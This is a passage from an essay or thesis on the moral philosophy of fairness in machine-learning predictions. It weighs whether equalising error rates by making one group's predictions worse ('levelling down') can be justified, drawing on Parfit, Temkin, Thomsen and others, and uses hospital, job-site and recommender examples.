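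## Whether equal but worse predictions can be justified

Levelling down can satisfy Meta's settlement, and a strong gap penalty can favour it in training. Whether it has any merit depends on why equality matters, which is a question in moral philosophy.

### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarian in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Telic egalitarians believe that it is "in itself bad if some people are worse off than others". Deontic egalitarians believe that inequality is unjust because of how someone brought it about, and they need not think that an equal outcome is better in itself.

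The levelling-down objection applies to the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, removing inequality must make the outcome better in at least one respect, even when some people lose and nobody gains. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* illustrates this with a world in which half the people are blind and blinding the other half would make everyone equal. Many people find it abominable to call that an improvement in any respect, and conclude that equality has no value of its own.

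Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are in total. Parfit calls these egalitarians pluralists and asks them to compare three populations. In one, everyone has a well-being of 150. In another, half are at 199 and half at 200. In the last, half are at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would put the 199/200 population first, because it has far more well-being and hardly any inequality. They would put the 101/200 population last, because its average is only 0.5 higher than that of the equal population and the gap between its two halves is 99.

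The penalised objective $E+\lambda D$ combines overall error and the error gap in the same way. If each population's score is its average well-being minus λ times its gap, the pluralists' ranking holds for any λ between about 0.005 and 49.5. Parfit thought pluralists have no principled way to weigh equality against total benefit and can only say that a particular choice seems right. Engineers who choose a penalty weight on moral grounds face the same difficulty.

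A pluralist can reply that blinding people would be far worse overall. Parfit (2012, *Utilitas*) argued that this does not answer the objection, because a theory can give the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts count in an outcome's favour. The critics claim that nothing counts in favour of the blinding.

Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect. He argues that the objection to levelling down gets much of its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one outcome cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He thinks this is false. A wasteful policy might leave people two centuries from now with poor lives, but different people would have been born under a different policy. The waste is then worse for none of them, yet it still seems bad. Justice may also require that people fare as well as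 they deserve, so a wicked person's flourishing could be bad even if it harmed nobody. Without the Slogan, an egalitarian can hold that undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair, while agreeing that other values often matter more.

Even if Temkin is right, his reply does little to support equal prediction error. Thomsen points out in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that egalitarians care about how people's lives go as a whole, and that equalising accuracy can make lives less equal. In the earlier LastFM comparison, women had better rankings than men with all ten models. Making women's rankings worse would narrow that gap, but someone who believes that women are worse off overall would have no egalitarian reason to do it.

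### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Many people who call themselves egalitarians mainly want to help those who are badly off. Parfit called this the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike the Principle of Equality, it does not depend on how people compare with one another. A third view, sufficiency, holds that what matters is whether everyone has enough.

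The table applies the three views to prediction, assuming that lower error is a benefit and that the worse-served group is also worse off.

| View | Levelling up | Transfer | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, alongside other values | Better | Depends on the weight given to equality | Better in one respect, usually worse overall |
| Priority | Better | Better if the weighted gain exceeds the loss | Worse |
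| Sufficiency | Better if it brings people up to the minimum | Better if it does so without pushing others below | Never better |

Prioritarians and supporters of sufficiency can reach different verdicts on the hypothetical models at the start. The transfer raised group A's error from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowered group B's from 1.20 to 1.10. Group A supplied four times as many entries, so a prioritarian would favour the transfer only if a benefit to group B counted more than four times as much as an equal benefit to group A. If 1.10 is the highest acceptable error, a supporter of sufficiency would favour the transfer without any such weighting, because group B now meets the standard and group A still does.

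However, sufficiency does little to prevent waste. Mild levelling down raised group A's error to 1.00 and left group B's at 1.20. Someone who cared only about the 1.10 standard would have no reason to want this change or to object to it.

The priority view rules out equal but worse predictions, but it has critics. Temkin notes that it permits vast increases in inequality for a slight improvement to the worst off. In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) objects that it can favour small benefits for people already well off over substantial benefits for others.

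### Minimum standards for each group

Researchers on fair machine learning seldom argue for strict equality, but Mittelstadt and colleagues think that many of the field's methods assume it by default. These methods require some rate to be equal across groups, then look for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. This tends to make the better-served group worse off.

Suppose a hospital's model gives each patient a risk score and recommends further tests for anyone above a threshold. The threshold can differ between two equally sized groups, A and B. With the most accurate threshold for each group, the model detects 80% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B. Moving a threshold slightly from its most accurate value barely reduces accuracy, but the loss grows roughly with the square of the change in the detection rate.

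The hospital could close the gap by raising group B's rate by 20 points, which would reduce accuracy in that group by 20² = 400 units. If it instead raised group B's rate by 10 points and lowered group A's by 10, accuracy would fall by 100 units in each group, or 200 in total. The most accurate model with equal rates therefore detects 70% of sick patients in both groups.

Overall this is a transfer, since group B gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" more broadly, to include losses like group A's. The thresholds are separate, so missing ten more sick patients in every hundred in group A does not help the hospital find anyone in group B.

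They consider possible justifications from philosophy and equality law, but conclude that researchers do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice. Levelling down can also do harm beyond the lost accuracy, by stigmatising people, weakening solidarity and missing chances to improve a disadvantaged group's position.

Their alternative is to set a minimum acceptable rate for each group and choose the most accurate model that meets it. With a minimum of 80%, the hospital would keep group A's threshold and lower group B's until the model detected 80% of sick patients in that group too. This would lower overall accuracy more than equalising both groups at 70%, because more healthy people in group B would have unnecessary tests, but the hospital would miss no additional sick patients in either group.

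For predicted ratings, the corresponding rule is to minimise overall error subject to

$$E_A\le c,\qquad E_B\le c$$

where c is the highest acceptable error. An exact solution cannot involve levelling down. If another model had a lower error for one group and no higher error for the other, it would also meet both limits and would have a lower overall error, so training would have chosen it instead.

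In the skewed worked example, the unpenalised model had errors of 0.104 and 0.464. With c set at 0.42, the best model that meets the standard has errors of 0.131 and 0.420, while the model with equal errors of 0.500 fails it for both groups. If c is 0.35, no setting meets the standard, because group B's error cannot fall below 0.40. A gap penalty would still have produced a model with a smaller gap, but under the standard the engineers would have to find better data or another kind of model, or decide not to use the system for group B.

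The rule does not prevent every loss. Group A's error rose here from 0.104 to 0.131, which is a transfer. A model that meets a limit in training may also exceed it on new data. Someone also has to choose c, and if it is too lenient, group B may still get much worse predictions than group A. A person who values equality for its own sake would still see that as a fault.

### Equality as a duty

Parity criteria require groups to have equal error rates or a similar kind of equality. Their supporters do not have to claim that levelling down improves the outcome. The philosopher Sune Holm reads these criteria as a form of deontic egalitarianism, in which whoever runs a prediction system owes the groups equal treatment, whether or not equality makes the outcome better.

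Parfit's lecture suggests that if an institution gives a good to some people, fairness may require it to give the good to everyone with the same claim. A public health service that offered one ethnic group a much more accurate test might wrong the others, even if their own test got no worse.

The difficult case is a gap that the designer can close only by harming the better-served group. Parfit explains that deontic egalitarians see no injustice in an inequality that nothing can be done about. The designer could do something about this gap by making the better-served group's predictions worse, even if the gap exists because the other group's ratings are noisy through nobody's fault.

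Whether equal but worse predictions can be justified depends on what the designer owes people. If they have a right to equal accuracy, the designer could have a duty to level down, though other duties might outweigh it. If they have a right only to an impartial process, the designer must collect data and search for a good model with equal care for both groups. Parfit notes that if equality matters only as a way to avoid favouritism, there is no case for correcting the result when an honest attempt at equal division fails. On this version of the deontic view, a company that neglected women's data would act wrongly, but there would be no case for a penalty that made men's predictions worse.

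Thomsen's objection also applies to the version that demands equal accuracy. Parfit's objection concerns whether levelling down makes an outcome better, whereas Thomsen asks whether anyone has a moral reason to level down. A deontic egalitarian who thinks someone does must explain what the worse-served group gains when this duty is fulfilled, or why a duty can exist without such a gain.

Another problem is that parity applies to groups, while duties of fairness are usually owed to individuals. Holm defended parity criteria using a fairness principle from the philosopher John Broome. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that in this context Broome's principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, which parity between groups does not provide. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for both groups. In group A, everyone has an 80% chance of a correct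 prediction. In group B, the model is always right for four fifths of the members and always wrong for the rest. This satisfies parity in accuracy, even though one fifth of group B has no chance of a correct prediction.

### Harm instead of parity

Thomsen rejects parity criteria altogether. He imagines a hospital whose system correctly classifies tumours as malignant or benign for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If nobody can improve accuracy for the minority, the hospital can achieve parity only by lowering accuracy for the majority to 95%. That would add 40 wrong diagnoses for every 1,000 majority patients and prevent none in the minority. Thomsen sees no moral reason to do this.

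In his view, an algorithm's unequal effects are morally bad when they cause harm. This leads to different conclusions depending on what the hospital could have done:

- If it could raise the minority's accuracy at no cost to the majority, failing to do so causes harm. This is a missed chance to level up.
- If the minority's accuracy is already as high as possible, the inequality does not harm the minority by producing avoidable errors, and only levelling down could remove it.
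- If the minority's accuracy could rise only at the majority's expense, the choice is whether to make a transfer, and the hospital has to compare the harms.

Equal numbers of errors can cause unequal harm. A missed tumour might kill a patient in one group but only make a patient in the other very ill. People who are poorer, or who have suffered discrimination, may also find it harder to recover from a wrong decision. This can justify reducing errors for a vulnerable group at the expense of more errors for others, even if the total stays the same or rises somewhat.

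On this account, even levelling down can sometimes be justified. Suppose a hospital diagnosed majority patients with a good algorithm and minority patients by tossing a coin. Besides receiving wrong diagnoses, minority patients would have reason to feel humiliated, and other people might take the difference as a sign that the groups deserve different treatment. Thomsen thinks that less visible inequalities can have similar effects. He concludes that developers have a reason to make treatment more equal until the added harm from lost accuracy exceeds the reduction in stigma and similar harms.

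The case for levelling down then depends on evidence. In the tumour example, the reduction in stigma would have to outweigh 40 extra misdiagnoses per 1,000 majority patients, which seems very unlikely. Each error by a film recommender does less harm, but unequal film recommendations probably cause less stigma too. The recommender experiments described above measured errors and rankings, so they do not show how large these effects are. Thomsen acknowledges that developers will often lack the information to minimise harm accurately.

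### Whether users compete for good recommendations

I have assumed so far that worse predictions for one group bring no direct benefit to the other, which is plausible for most recommenders. A good is rivalrous, or subtractable, if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, repeat an argument Ekstrand had made with other co-authors that useful recommendations are not subtractable in most domains. For example, if Joe gets a good film suggestion, nobody else's suggestions become worse.

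They therefore treat a gap in quality as a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that the system gives some people poor recommendations. Training the system to minimise the gap risks making users compete unnecessarily. If a music service does badly in one region because its information about local songs is poor, the company could improve that information or build a separate product, as Spotify did for children.

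Factor models complicate the argument because groups may compete for limited rank during training, as Kassab and colleagues demonstrate. The capacity to produce good recommendations can therefore be scarce, even though the recommendations themselves are not scarce once the model is trained.

This competition can justify making one group's predictions worse to improve another's, but not levelling down, which makes one group's predictions worse without helping the other. Dropping a shared pattern helps the other group only if the model uses the freed space for a pattern that group needs. Shrinking the vectors of group A's users makes their predictions worse without freeing any space. Groups can also help each other. In the resampling experiments, men's ratings improved predictions for women.

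The non-rivalry argument is weaker when people use recommendations to compete for something scarce. Suppose a job site has 60 interchangeable vacancies and two groups of 100 users, all equally qualified. The site shows the vacancies to 90 people in group A and 60 in group B. Everyone who sees them applies, and employers choose among the applicants at random.

| Recommendations | Applicants, A / B | Chance per applicant | Jobs, group A | Jobs, group B |
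|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 60 | 40% | 36 | 24 |
| Levelling down | 60 / 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Levelling up | 90 / 90 | 33% | 30 | 30 |

Here levelling down gives group B six more jobs without improving its recommendations. Levelling down the recommendations therefore transfers jobs to group B, which a prioritarian could support if group B were worse off. Levelling up divides the jobs in the same way but also gives employers more choice, which would matter if some applicants were more suitable than others. However, 120 people then apply without success, compared with 60 under levelling down.

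Levelling down helps group B only if jobs are scarce. With 200 vacancies, every applicant would get a job, so levelling down would take 30 jobs from group A without giving any to group B. The scarce good must also pass to the group that needs it. An ad impression withdrawn from a man, for example, may go to another advertiser.

When a system ranks people themselves, equal error can be the wrong goal even though places are scarce. Thomsen gives the example of a university that uses an algorithm to rank hundreds of applicants and admits the top 100. Retraining the algorithm changes who gets in but not how many, and an applicant it overrates benefits from the mistake. If many members of group A rank just below the cut-off and few just above it, adding random error to their scores would lift more of them into the top 100 than it pushed out. Group A would gain places at group B's expense, even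 though its predictions would be worse.
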